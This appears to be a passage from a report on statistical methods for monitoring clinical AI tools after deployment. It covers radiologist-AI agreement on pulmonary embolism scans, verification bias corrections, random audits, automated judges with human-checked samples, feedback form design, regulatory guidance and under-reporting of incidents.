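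That follow-up will also help show whether finding more cancers benefited the women. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and in some women never would, accounted for 0.6 of the one additional cancer per 1,000. The increase in invasive cancers was 7.8 percent and could be due to chance.

### Agreement on pulmonary embolism

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. It can kill within hours, so doctors who suspect one order a CT scan. Several companies sell AI that looks for clots on these scans. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied one such tool at eight sites of a large academic health system. They collected 117,063 scans from 2012 to 2024, signed by 389 radiologists, and used software to extract the diagnosis from each report. The sites introduced the AI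 between August 2019 and July 2022. When the AI detects an embolism, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert.

Radiologists agreed with the AI in 97 percent of cases when it flagged no embolism and in 84 percent when it flagged one. Both figures come from the period with AI, when 187 radiologists were active. They are averages over radiologists, so someone who read seven scans counts as much as someone who read 1,000. Counting every scan equally gives 98 and 84 percent. The first figure rises because radiologists with few scans were more likely to report an embolism that the AI had not flagged.

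Even these records are not quite complete. An AI result exists for 53,880 of the 62,915 scans from that period, or 86 percent. Missing results can considerably affect a tool's measured performance. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* evaluates an AI tool that looks for clots on scans ordered for other reasons. The tool did not analyse 21.3 percent of the eligible scans. Its sensitivity, the share of emboli it found, was 65.6 percent on the scans it analysed but 60.0 percent on all eligible scans.

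High agreement is also easy to achieve when a disease is uncommon. Radiologists reported an embolism on about 10.5 percent of the scans with an AI result, so a program that never flagged anything would have agreed with them on about 89.5 percent. The actual tool agreed with them on 96.7 percent.

The radiologists could see the AI's result before they signed. They rejected about 30 percent of its positive findings in the first year, but only 12 percent by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned from experience that these findings were usually right. They may also have developed automation bias, the habit of relying on software without checking it, or deferred to the AI to reduce their legal risk. Agreement would rise in each case, but accuracy would improve only if the radiologists had been wrong to reject the findings before.

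Agreement also varied by radiologist. Some rejected half of the AI's positive findings, and others rejected almost none. The researchers divided radiologists into four groups by how often they moved the cursor over the image attached to an alert. The group with the second-highest rate agreed with 91 percent of positive findings, while the groups with the lowest and highest rates both agreed with 81 percent. The researchers suspect that the lowest group bypassed the AI and the highest group examined its evidence critically. A hospital's agreement rate therefore partly reflects which radiologists are on duty.

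Later scans give only limited evidence of whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Among patients who had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist had rejected an AI alert, the radiologist and the AI both found an embolism on the later scan in 31 percent and both found none in 65 percent. These percentages are consistent with a group of only 26 patients. Only 3.8 percent of all patients had a second scan within 30 days, and they were not a random selection. Patients were more than twice as likely to return if only the radiologist had diagnosed an embolism as if neither the radiologist nor the AI had found one. A clot can also dissolve or form between two scans, so even a perfect second reading would not prove that the first was wrong.

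### Reviewing only the disagreements

Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, asked experts to review the scans on which AI and radiologists disagreed. Carey, in *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, reports results that Shlomit Goldberg-Stein presented at a conference in December 2024. The radiologist and an AI tool made by Aidoc disagreed on 708 (2.18 percent) of the 32,501 scans read between September 2021 and February 2023. The experts found the radiologist right in 545 (77 percent) of the disagreements and the AI right in 163 (23 percent).

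The published version of the study has different figures. According to Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, the AI was right in only 11.3 percent of disagreements. The share of the AI's positive findings that radiologists agreed with rose from 91.5 to 93.8 percent. Expert review can't change that share, so the researchers must also have corrected how they recorded some of the original readings. Signed reports are evidently not always easy to classify as "embolism" or "no embolism".

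Northwell's review is fairer than Dana-Farber's, which could only improve the AI's score. At Northwell, experts could rule for either side. But they still left the agreements unchecked. The published percentages fit these counts:

| | Radiologist reported an embolism | Radiologist reported none |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the scan | 2,717 | 181, of which experts confirmed 26 |
| AI did not flag it | 538, of which experts confirmed 483 | 29,065 |

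The experts judged 719 scans, and the other 31,782 have only the radiologist's reading and the AI's result. In a statement that Iversen quotes, Goldberg-Stein put the sensitivity of radiologists with access to the AI at 99.2 percent. That matches 3,200 of 3,226 emboli, but the 3,226 include only emboli that the radiologist or the AI found. An embolism that both missed counts as a correct negative for both.

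Because there are so many agreed negatives, a small error rate among them would have a large effect.

| Agreed negatives with an embolism | Emboli missed by both | Radiologists' sensitivity | AI's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.2% | 85.0% |
| 0.5% | 145 | 94.9% | 81.4% |
| 1% | 291 | 91.0% | 78.0% |

These error rates are hypothetical, and the true rate may be lower. But automation bias would make the problem worse while improving the published figures. Suppose the AI misses a small clot that the radiologist would have found alone, and the radiologist, reassured by the absence of an alert, misses it too. The case then counts as an agreement, which nobody reviews, rather than a disagreement that experts would have reviewed.

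Goldberg-Stein said at the conference that this was not a study of diagnostic accuracy. Reviewing disagreements makes sense for catching individual errors because it directs scarce expert time to scans where at least one reading must be wrong. Northwell also corrected patients' reports where necessary.

To measure accuracy, researchers have to examine agreements as well as disagreements. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, two additional senior radiologists reviewed every scan, so the review was not limited to disagreements. The study then introduced another kind of selection by excluding the hardest scans, on which the experts could not reach a confident verdict. A British protocol, *Artificial intelligence to improve the detection and risk stratification*, provides for expert review of a subset of scans both with and without a reported embolism.

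### Correcting for verification bias

A hospital can estimate the AI's accuracy even if experts check only some of its negative results. The standard method, by Begg and Greenes, applies the error rate among the checked negatives to the unchecked ones.

Suppose an AI reads 10,000 scans and flags 1,000 for embolism. Experts check all 1,000 and confirm an embolism in 800. They also check a random 450 of the 9,000 unflagged scans and find an embolism in nine.

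| | Checked | Embolism | No embolism | Estimated emboli among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 positive scans | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 800 |
| 9,000 negative scans | 450 | 9 | 441 | 180 |

On the checked scans alone, the AI found 800 of 809 emboli, a sensitivity of 99 percent. But the nine missed emboli came from a twentieth of the negative scans. They are 2 percent of the 450, and 2 percent of 9,000 is 180. The corrected sensitivity is

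800 / (800 + 180) = 82 percent.

The checked scans understate specificity, the share of scans without an embolism that the AI correctly left unflagged. On those scans it is 441 / (441 + 200), or 69 percent. The correction raises the 441 to 8,820 and specificity to 98 percent. The AI misses nearly a fifth of emboli and rarely raises a false alarm, but someone who looked only at the checked scans would think that it misses almost none and raises many false alarms.

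The predictive values need no correction. An embolism is present in 80 percent of flagged scans and absent in 98 percent of unflagged ones, both before and after correction. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that predictive values stay unbiased as long as the decision to check depends only on the test's result.

The corrected sensitivity is uncertain because each of the nine emboli found represents 20 among all negative scans. With nine in 450, the true share among all negative scans could be from about 1.1 to 3.8 percent, so the sensitivity could be from 70 to 89 percent.

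Cronin and Vickers (2008) show in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* how unstable the method becomes when experts find very few missed cases. In their example, 100 of 500 patients have a suspicious image and 40 of the other 400 have a biopsy. The corrected sensitivity is 77 percent if two of those 40 biopsies show disease, 87 percent if only one does, and 100 percent if none does.

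They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10 percent had the definitive test, mostly those with high scores. The true AUROC was 0.75, but 95 percent of the corrected estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86, about as imprecise as a study of 100 people who all have the definitive test. Giving more people the definitive test did not improve precision unless it found more missed cases. In one version, 60 percent of participants had the test, but almost none of those tested had a low score, and the estimates were just as scattered.

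The correction also assumes that the checked negatives resemble the unchecked ones. Suppose doctors ask for a second reading of 450 negative scans because the patients remain short of breath. If experts again find nine emboli, but only 0.5 percent of the remaining 8,550 scans contain one, the AI has missed about 52 emboli in total. Its true sensitivity is 94 percent, but the correction still gives 82 percent. The correction would instead overestimate sensitivity if doctors asked for second readings mainly to reassure patients at low risk.

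Sometimes researchers check every patient but use a weaker test for some. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of PIOPED, a study of an older scan for pulmonary embolism. Of 131 patients with a normal or nearly normal scan, 57 had an angiogram, the definitive test at the time. For the other 74, the researchers relied on follow-up to reveal any embolism. Follow-up would miss small clots that dissolve without causing symptoms, so the scan could look more accurate than it was.

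### Which measures selection distorts

In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated how different kinds of selection affect the usual measures of accuracy. They generated 10,000 cases and a model that predicted each case's risk as well as possible. They then hid the outcomes of some cases and calculated the model's performance from the rest. The model's true sensitivity and positive predictive value (the share of positive predictions that are correct) were both 0.75, and its true AUROC was 0.84.

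| Outcome more often known for | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | AUROC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular kind of case | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | Correct |
| Cases that are hard to predict | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 | Correct |
| Cases that are easy to predict | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 | Correct |
| Patients without the condition | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.84 | Risks seem too high |
| Patients with the condition | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.84 | Risks seem too low |

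Calibration compares predicted risks with actual outcomes. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 20 percent, about 20 of them should have the condition. When selection depends only on the features that the model uses, patients with the same predicted risk are equally likely to have the condition whether or not their outcome is known, so calibration stays correct. But the cases with known outcomes contain too many hard ones, which lowers the other measures, or too many easy ones, which raises them.

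When selection depends on the outcome, sensitivity and AUROC do not change. Positive predictive value, the same measure as the ChatEHR classifier's precision, changes with the share of patients who have the condition. Accuracy stayed at 0.75 in these two scenarios only because sensitivity and specificity happened to be equal.

In the embolism example above, experts checked all positive scans and few negative ones, so selection depended on the AI's result alone. The predictive values were correct, but sensitivity and specificity were wrong. At Northwell, whether a scan was reviewed depended on both the AI's result and the radiologist's reading, and the reading depends on whether the patient has an embolism. That kind of selection can distort predictive values as well as sensitivity and specificity.

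Inverse probability weighting restored the true values in every scenario. But Corbin and colleagues knew each outcome's chance of being observed because they had set it. In the last two rows, that chance depends on the outcome itself, so a hospital would need the missing outcomes to estimate it.

An AI tool can also create this selection. Corbin and colleagues trained models on Stanford records to predict the results of three common blood tests, then simulated alerts advising clinicians not to order a test whose result was almost certain. If clinicians follow the advice, the hospital never gets the results that the model predicted with the most confidence. Only the difficult cases remain, and in the simulation the measured AUROC fell by up to 20 percent although the model had not changed. A hospital relying on that measurement might switch off a tool that was working as intended.

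The remedy is to withhold a small share of alerts at random. If the software withholds 5 percent of them, clinicians order those tests as usual, and each result counts 20 times because it represents 20 predictions. The analyst must also exclude tests that clinicians ordered despite an alert, since their reasons for ignoring it may not appear in the records. In the simulations, this method recovered the true AUROC on average, but the estimates became less precise as the share of withheld alerts fell.

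Under a similar design, the software in the German mammography study would have randomly selected which examinations radiologists could read with AI, and the researchers would not have needed to model the radiologists' choices. For embolism, withholding alerts could delay treatment for patients with a dangerous clot. A hospital can avoid that risk by showing every alert and randomly selecting which scans experts reread.

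## Checking a random sample of unrated cases

Experts can review a random sample of cases, including those no clinician rated. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, took this approach with AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes for mistakes during a visit. A green tick means the tool found no problems. Yellow marks advice that the clinician can choose to open, and a red warning stays on screen until the clinician acknowledges it.

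In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report a study in which Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool from January 30 to April 18, 2025. For the other clinicians, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording its responses without displaying them. The comparison covers 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without it.

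Penda's software logged every response, so managers could see how often a visit ended with a red warning unresolved. This "left in red" rate started at 35 to 40 percent both for clinicians who had the tool and for those who didn't. Managers then coached the clinicians who had the tool and told them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. Their rate fell to 20 percent, while the other group's stayed at about 40 percent.

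The left-in-red rate covers every visit without anyone having to fill in a form. But it measures whether clinicians cleared the AI's warnings, not whether they treated patients correctly. Clinicians who knew that managers were watching the rate also had a reason to reword their notes until the warning went away.

Clinicians could rate each response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They rated 19,493 of 155,450 responses (12.5 percent), and 94.5 percent of the ratings were positive.

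To measure the quality of care, the researchers drew a random sample of 5,666 visits and showed the records to 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study was about AI. They scored the history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

In the main part of the study, which began on March 1, diagnostic errors were 16.0 percent less common with the tool (95 percent confidence interval 6.9 to 24.2) and treatment errors were 12.7 percent less common (6.8 to 18.3). The published figures imply that physicians still found a diagnostic error in about 29 percent of visits with the tool and a treatment error in about 49 percent.

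In the random sample, physicians also found mistakes that the AI had missed. They found a treatment error in 34 percent of visits where the tool's final response on treatment was green, compared with 68 percent where it was red. Clinicians are unlikely to give a thumbs-down to a green response that overlooked a mistake, because they would have to notice the mistake first.

The physicians judged visits and not the AI's messages, so their scores can't confirm or refute the 94.5 percent approval. They also agreed only moderately on whether a visit contained an error, with pairs of physicians scoring 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may reflect better documentation. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not clearly differ between the groups,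 but Penda reached only 39 percent of patients by phone. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians.

### A plan for 10,000 outputs

A hospital can apply the same idea directly to an AI tool's outputs. In an invented example, a tool produces 10,000 outputs, and clinicians rate 200 of them and reject 33 percent of those. Reviewers then check 300 outputs drawn at random from the other 9,800 and find that 12 percent are poor.

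| | Outputs | Judged | Share poor | Estimated number poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated | 200 | 200 | 33% | 66 |
| Unrated | 9,800 | 300 | 12% | 1,176 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 12.4% | 1,242 |

The estimate for all outputs is 12.4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 9 to 16 percent. Each output in the random sample represents almost 33 unrated ones, while each rated output represents only itself. Pooling the 500 judgements without weighting them accordingly would give 20.4 percent.

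The ratings barely affect the estimate, which would be 13.8 percent if clinicians had rejected all 200 rated outputs and 11.8 percent if they had accepted them all.

The hospital can now also estimate how selective the ratings are. Clinicians rated about 5.3 percent of the poor outputs and 1.5 percent of the good ones. The correlation between an output being rated and being poor is about 0.09. This correlation is the term in Meng's formula that nobody can calculate from the ratings alone.

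The precision of a random audit depends almost entirely on how many outputs reviewers check. Even if the tool had produced 100,000 outputs, 300 reviews would give nearly the same margin of error. To halve the margin, the hospital would need about 1,200 reviews.

Detecting a change takes more reviews than many hospitals might expect. If the share of poor outputs rises from 12 to 18 percent and the hospital repeats the audit with another 300 outputs, it has only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that hospitals should decide in advance how often they will accept a false alarm and how large a decline matters, then test whether performance has fallen by more than that amount. The paper covers predictive models and excludes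 tools that generate text, but the reasoning applies to both.

Dolin and colleagues also warn that an average can hide a decline in one group of patients. A clinic that produces 5 percent of the outputs would get only about 15 of the 300 reviews. If the hospital is worried about that clinic, it has to review a larger sample from it and give each of those reviews less weight in the overall estimate.

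A random sample stays random only if reviewers finish it. The physicians at Davis completed only 57 percent of their reviews. At that rate, reviewers would return 171 of the 300 cases, and nobody would know whether they had skipped the longest or most confusing ones. The hospital should therefore give reviewers protected time, and it should choose a sample of 150 over one of 300 if reviewers would finish only the smaller one.

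### Rejections that are not errors

The calculation above mixes clinicians' rejections with reviewers' judgements. A clinician may reject a correct answer because it is wordy, or accept a wrong one without checking it. To compare rated and unrated outputs by the same standard, reviewers also need to judge some of the rated ones. These should be mixed in with the unrated outputs so that reviewers can't tell which ones clinicians rejected.

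Statisticians call this design two-phase sampling. The hospital first records easily collected information about every output, such as whether a clinician rated it and what the rating was. It then groups the outputs by this information, and reviewers examine a random sample from each group.

| Clinician's response | Outputs | Reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
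| Thumbs-down | 66 | 30 | 18 (60%) | 40 |
| Thumbs-up | 134 | 30 | 3 (10%) | 13 |
| None | 9,800 | 300 | 36 (12%) | 1,176 |
| All | 10,000 | 360 | 57 | 1,229 |

The extra 60 reviews hardly change the overall error rate, which is 12.3 percent, but they do explain why the ratings were so far off. Reviewers find errors in about 26 percent of the rated outputs, while clinicians rejected 33 percent. Roughly a third of the gap between 33 and 12.3 percent is due to clinicians rejecting some correct outputs and accepting some wrong ones. The rest is due to clinicians being more likely to rate outputs that contain errors.

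Reviewers can sample a larger share of cases from some groups than from others, as long as the hospital knows the chance that a case in each group is selected. Suppose an automated checker flags 1,000 of the unrated outputs, and half of the flagged outputs are poor, compared with 8 percent of the unflagged ones.

| How 300 reviews are divided | Poor outputs that reviewers find | Margin of error for unrated outputs |
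|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the flags | 37 | ±3.7 points |
| 150 flagged, 150 unflagged | 87 | ±4.0 points |
| 50 flagged, 250 unflagged | 45 | ±3.3 points |

Concentrating reviews on flagged outputs more than doubles the number of errors found, but it makes the estimated error rate slightly less precise, because most outputs are unflagged and only 150 of those are now reviewed. A hospital that wants examples to send to the vendor should divide its reviews differently from one that wants to know how often the tool fails.

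### Rare harm

A random audit of a few hundred cases provides little information about rare events. If reviewers find no serious harm in 300 outputs, the true rate could still be about 1 percent, or about 100 dangerous outputs in 10,000.

If a share p of outputs is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n outputs contains no harmful ones is (1 − p) to the power n. This limit is the largest plausible p, the value that makes that chance 5 percent, and is about 3 / n. With 300 reviews, it is about 1 percent. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 outputs and find no harm.

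A small random sample cannot rule out rare harm, as an audit at Penda shows. Before Penda built the version with coloured warnings, its quality team audited 100 randomly selected cases in which clinicians had asked an earlier version for advice. One record had too little information to judge. The team rated 85 of the other 99 responses as good or outstanding and none as harmful, which gave Penda reason to continue. But finding no harm in 99 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 percent. Clinicians used the early version in about 60 percent of visits, and Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so a rate of 3 percent would mean about 7,000 harmful responses a year.

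To find rare harm, a hospital still depends on people who notice problems and report them, like the clinicians who alerted staff within minutes to the broken antidepressant warning. An automated search can also help reviewers focus on cases where harm is more likely.

### An automated judge with a human-checked sample

Expert review is expensive, but a language model can score every output. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. An automated judge scores all the outputs, and reviewers check a random sample to measure how far its scores are from theirs:

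estimate = judge's rate over all outputs + (reviewers' rate − judge's rate) in the random sample.

Suppose the judge marks 15 percent of the 9,800 unrated outputs as poor. In the random sample of 300, it marks 42 outputs (14 percent) as poor, while reviewers mark 36 (12 percent). The judge therefore overestimates the rate of poor outputs by about two points, and the corrected estimate for all unrated outputs is 15 − 2 = 13 percent.

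This is more precise than using the reviewers alone, as long as the judge and the reviewers usually agree. If they disagree on 18 of the 300 outputs, the margin of error is 2.8 points instead of 3.7. Without the judge, reviewers would have to check about 530 outputs to get the same margin. But if the judge and the reviewers disagreed on more than about 32 of the 300, the estimate would be less precise than one based on the reviewers alone. Analysts can avoid this by giving the judge's scores less weight.

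The judge can be biased without biasing the estimate, because reviewers measure its bias on a random sample of outputs. With the AI grader considered earlier for MedAgentBrief's drafts, the hospital had to assume that the grader made mistakes at the same rates on rated and unrated drafts. The hospital doesn't need that assumption if reviewers check a random sample of drafts.

Using the clinicians' ratings as the human-checked sample would save money, but it can make the estimate wrong. Clinicians are especially likely to rate outputs with faults that annoy them, and these may include faults that the judge overlooks. The correction measured on rated outputs therefore doesn't apply to the rest. Suppose the judge marks 25 percent of the 200 rated outputs as poor, whereas clinicians rejected 33 percent. The correction would add 8 points, giving an estimate of 23 percent, nearly double the correct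 figure.

The Penda study shows why the correction is needed even when the judge seems reliable. Korom and colleagues had two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the visits with the same instructions as the physicians. The models' ratings agreed with the physicians' more often than two physicians' ratings agreed with each other. Yet AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 21.5 percent according to GPT-4.1's ratings and 19.1 percent according to o3's, both above the upper limit of the interval estimated from the physicians' ratings (18.3 percent).

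Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that language models score highly, because AI Consult is itself a language model. That would raise the scores more than the quality of care. The researchers propose using language models for routine monitoring after physicians have validated them on a subset of cases. For this to work, the hospital must choose the subset at random and subtract the bias measured in it. High agreement between the models and physicians would not have been enough to reveal the inflated effect.

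An automated judge can also share the weaknesses of the tool it judges. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for an AI that looks for brain bleeds on scans. Five additional models examine each scan, and the share that agree with the main AI serves as a confidence score. The monitor's errors typically involve very subtle bleeds or findings that closely resemble bleeds, which radiologists also find difficult. A hospital using such a monitor should have experts reread a random sample of the scans on which all the models agree, since these may include bleeds that every model missed.

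### Asking users about randomly chosen outputs

Software can also select outputs at random and prompt users for feedback on them. If it does this for 5 percent of outputs, a clinician who uses the tool 20 times a day gets about one request a day. For 10,000 outputs, the hospital would send 500 requests.

Clinicians can ignore a request to rate a randomly chosen output, but the hospital knows which cases it asked about and has a realistic chance of hearing about most of them. If clinicians answer 60 percent of the requests, the worst-case bounds for the sampled outputs are 40 percentage points wide, compared with 98 points for all outputs when clinicians voluntarily rate only 2 percent of them.

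The hospital can learn more by also randomly varying how hard it tries to get an answer. For example, it could send 4,000 requests and follow up a random half of them with a reminder.

| | Answered | Rejected, among answers | Rejections per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 40% | 18% | 7.2 |
| Reminder | 70% | 14% | 9.8 |

The reminder brings in another 30 answers per 100 requests but only 2.6 more rejections. Clinicians who answer only after a reminder reject about 9 percent of outputs, half the rate of those who answer unprompted. This is direct evidence that clinicians with complaints answer more readily. If clinicians would also reject about 9 percent of the outputs that remain unrated, the overall rejection rate would be about 12 percent.

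This comparison is stronger than the usual one between early and late answers because reminders were randomly assigned. It still assumes that a reminder affects whether clinicians answer but not what they answer. A clinician might press thumbs-down out of irritation at the reminder.

It's better to request feedback after the clinician has finished with the output, although they may have forgotten some details by then. An earlier request may prompt a more careful reading than usual, so the hospital would learn how the tool performs with unusually attentive users. Random requests reduce nonresponse bias in opinions, but users can report only what they noticed, so the hospital still needs expert review to find out how many errors they miss.

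### How the form affects the answers

Some feedback forms make a negative rating more work than a positive one. PACS-AI is an open-source platform that runs AI models on medical images inside a hospital. A positive rating takes only a click, but a negative rating opens a questionnaire about the reason. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports 638 ratings over 13 weeks at the Montreal Heart Institute. They covered 14.9 percent of the reports the models returned, and 498 of the ratings (78.1 percent) were positive.

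A clinician who expects a questionnaire may decide not to rate a poor result, or may press the positive button to finish quickly. Kadoury and colleagues did not test for this. If the questionnaire deterred half of the people who would have left a negative rating, there would have been 280 such ratings without it, and the negative share would have been 36 percent instead of 22.

The questionnaire does produce useful information. Of the 140 negative ratings, 41 concerned a missed finding, 33 a disagreement about a measurement, and 19 the wrong set of images or the wrong side of the body. Another 38, or 27 percent, were about slow results or unclear text, which have little to do with whether the AI was right.

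A hospital could keep these benefits while reducing the imbalance. The software could save the rating first and make the follow-up questions optional, or it could ask them after a random share of both positive and negative ratings. Asking people who pressed thumbs-up whether they had checked the result against the images would also show how far their approval can be trusted.

The 14.9 percent response rate is hard to interpret. It implies about 4,300 reports in 13 weeks, but the models completed only 515 jobs in almost seven weeks of June and July, so one job may produce several reports. Clinicians consulted the AI's results in at most about 110 procedures a month, while the models processed about 260 studies a month. Many unrated reports were probably never opened. If so, the response rate among reports that someone read is higher than 14.9 percent. Kadoury and colleagues warn that agreement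 rates are biased estimates of accuracy, because clinicians review flagged and disputed cases more often than others.

Requiring a rating removes the choice of whether to respond. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) tested a summarising tool from the records company Epic at UC San Diego Health. Ten physicians tried it on recent patient records in August and September 2024, and the vendor required a rating for each summary. The physicians rated 75 of 208 summaries (36 percent) negatively.

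None of those ratings are missing, so selective response can't bias them. But the ten physicians were evaluating the tool in a test environment before its release, so they had agreed to spend time on it. In a busy clinic, someone who can't continue without rating may press whichever button is nearest. If 12 percent of outputs are poor and 30 percent of required ratings are automatic thumbs-ups, only 8.4 percent of ratings will be negative, even with a 100 percent response rate. Kahl and colleagues collected no data on careless answers.

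Some summaries with positive ratings also had critical comments. Physicians commented on 147 of the 208 summaries, and the most common complaint, with 46 instances, was missing information. A single button can't show whether a useful summary is complete or lacks something important. One physician, for example, pointed out that a summary left out the patient's evaluation for a kidney transplant.

| Design | Likely distortion | What a hospital could do |
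|---|---|---|
| Optional thumbs | Strong reactions dominate | Ask about randomly chosen outputs as well |
| Questions only after a thumbs-down | Too few negative ratings | Ask follow-up questions after a random share of all ratings |
| Required rating | Automatic answers | Compare ratings with expert reviews of the same outputs |
| Random request | Some people still don't answer | Send reminders to a random half |

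Requiring clinicians to rate every output is probably the worst use of their time. The same effort would be better spent on careful answers about a random 5% of outputs.

### What professional bodies and regulators recommend

In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists advises British hospitals to regularly compare the AI's results with a reference standard, ideally pathology or the patient's eventual outcome, and to track how often radiologists disagree with the AI. The College treats feedback from users as an early warning of problems that a formal audit may miss. It lets each department decide how many cases to review, in proportion to the risk.

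The College does not ask for a random sample, but one would improve its worked example, an audit of AI that detects pneumothorax (collapsed lung) on chest X-rays. In the simple version, staff review every X-ray the AI flagged, which shows how often its warnings are right but not what it misses. In the more thorough version, software extracts the diagnosis from each radiologist's report, and experts examine the cases where the AI and the radiologist disagree. When both agree that the lung is normal, the audit counts the AI as correct.

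As with the embolism scans, this hides the cases that both missed. Experts could look for them by rereading a few hundred X-rays chosen at random from the agreed negatives.

The College argues that a department may not need a full expert review to detect change, provided that it uses the same method each time. In its example, a rise in disagreement from 3 to 8 percent prompts an investigation. Such a rise is a reasonable trigger, but a steady disagreement rate is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because radiologists may also become more willing to accept the AI's findings, as they did with the embolism alerts.

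Some failures show up clearly in the AI's own output. After a routine software upgrade to a mammography system, the share of examinations that an AI tool flagged for recall tripled to nearly half. Staff could see this without any feedback or expert review.

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the US FDA asked how organisations monitor AI-enabled medical devices in practice, including how they balance expert and automated review and how best to incorporate user feedback into model updates. It also asked about gaps in data, but not about how to choose cases for review or account for users who give no feedback. The agency stressed that the document was for discussion and set no policy.

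The FDA received more than 100 replies, according to MedTech Dive, and they disagreed mainly about who should do the monitoring. Hospitals and surgeons wanted manufacturers to be responsible. The manufacturers' group AdvaMed wanted the FDA to rely on existing quality rules, and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that models that don't update themselves may not need monitoring after release. The mammography example is a good reason to doubt that argument, because the images changed while the AI stayed the same.

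The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) points out that rural hospitals and others with few resources may lack the staff for continuing measurement. That is a serious obstacle to random audits. Several small hospitals using the same tool could share reviewers and pool their samples, although the pooled average could hide a problem at one hospital. Vendors could also pay for the reviews, but they should not choose the cases.

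The reply most relevant to this kind of monitoring came from the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology (2025), whose members study the effects of medical products in large populations. The society regards user feedback and how often clinicians override a device as early signs that its performance is changing. It warns that missing or biased data can produce false alarms, and suggests reviewing patients' charts to fill gaps. For low-risk devices, it recommends automated monitoring with periodic human audits; for riskier ones, it wants experts to judge the anomalies that software flags. Hospitals should also have these experts review some unflagged cases, or errors that the software misses will stay hidden in the devices where they matter most.

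On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper on generative AI that covers monitoring after release, among other topics. The paper received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

In November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, head of ECRI, a nonprofit that collects reports of problems with medical devices, said it had an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in hospitals. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part and has begun accepting problem reports about AI. Schabacker also questioned how much protection a nominal human check provides. A hospital that requires a clinician to look at every image still has to audit those checks to learn how often they catch a serious error.

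### How many incidents go unreported

Incident reporting is voluntary for most clinicians, so it has the same weakness as ratings. At the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026, the radiologist Hugh Harvey said anyone looking at the published incident reports would think AI in radiology was incredibly safe, because so few people file them. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, quotes Harvey's estimate, based on experience rather than measurement, that radiologists see discrepancies in up to 5 to 10 percent of their reports, many of them harmless.

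Harvey blames the effort of giving feedback, since a busy radiologist won't search through documentation for a vendor's email address. Some people in the audience didn't give feedback because they feared that someone might use a recorded disagreement with the AI against them. Another speaker, Sergey Morozov, added that when radiologists do reject a finding, somebody has to check whether they were right.

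The American Hospital Association also notes that the form manufacturers must use to report adverse events to the FDA classifies them only as malfunctions, injuries or deaths. It has no field for failures particular to AI, such as a mismatch between the patients in the training data and those at the hospital, so even a careful report may not help anyone recognise a pattern.

The number of patient safety reports at Penda did not show how common errors were. Any member of staff could file a report, and in ten weeks they filed 12, or about three for every 10,000 visits in the study. Physicians who reviewed the random sample found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits. Most of those errors would not have led to harm that anyone noticed, so dividing the number of reports by the number of errors would not give a reporting rate.

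The reports were also valuable because two of them concerned patients who died, and a random sample of 5,666 visits could easily have missed both cases. AI Consult had produced red warnings in both. One patient's clinician was in the group that could not see the warnings. The other death occurred early in the study, when the warnings did not always appear, and the researchers could not tell whether the clinician had seen them.

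A random audit can measure under-reporting if reviewers check whether anyone had already reported each error they find. In the two-phase example above, clinicians had given a thumbs-down to about 40 of an estimated 1,229 outputs with errors, or 3 percent. Repeating the audit would show whether a later rise in complaints came from more errors or only from more reporting.
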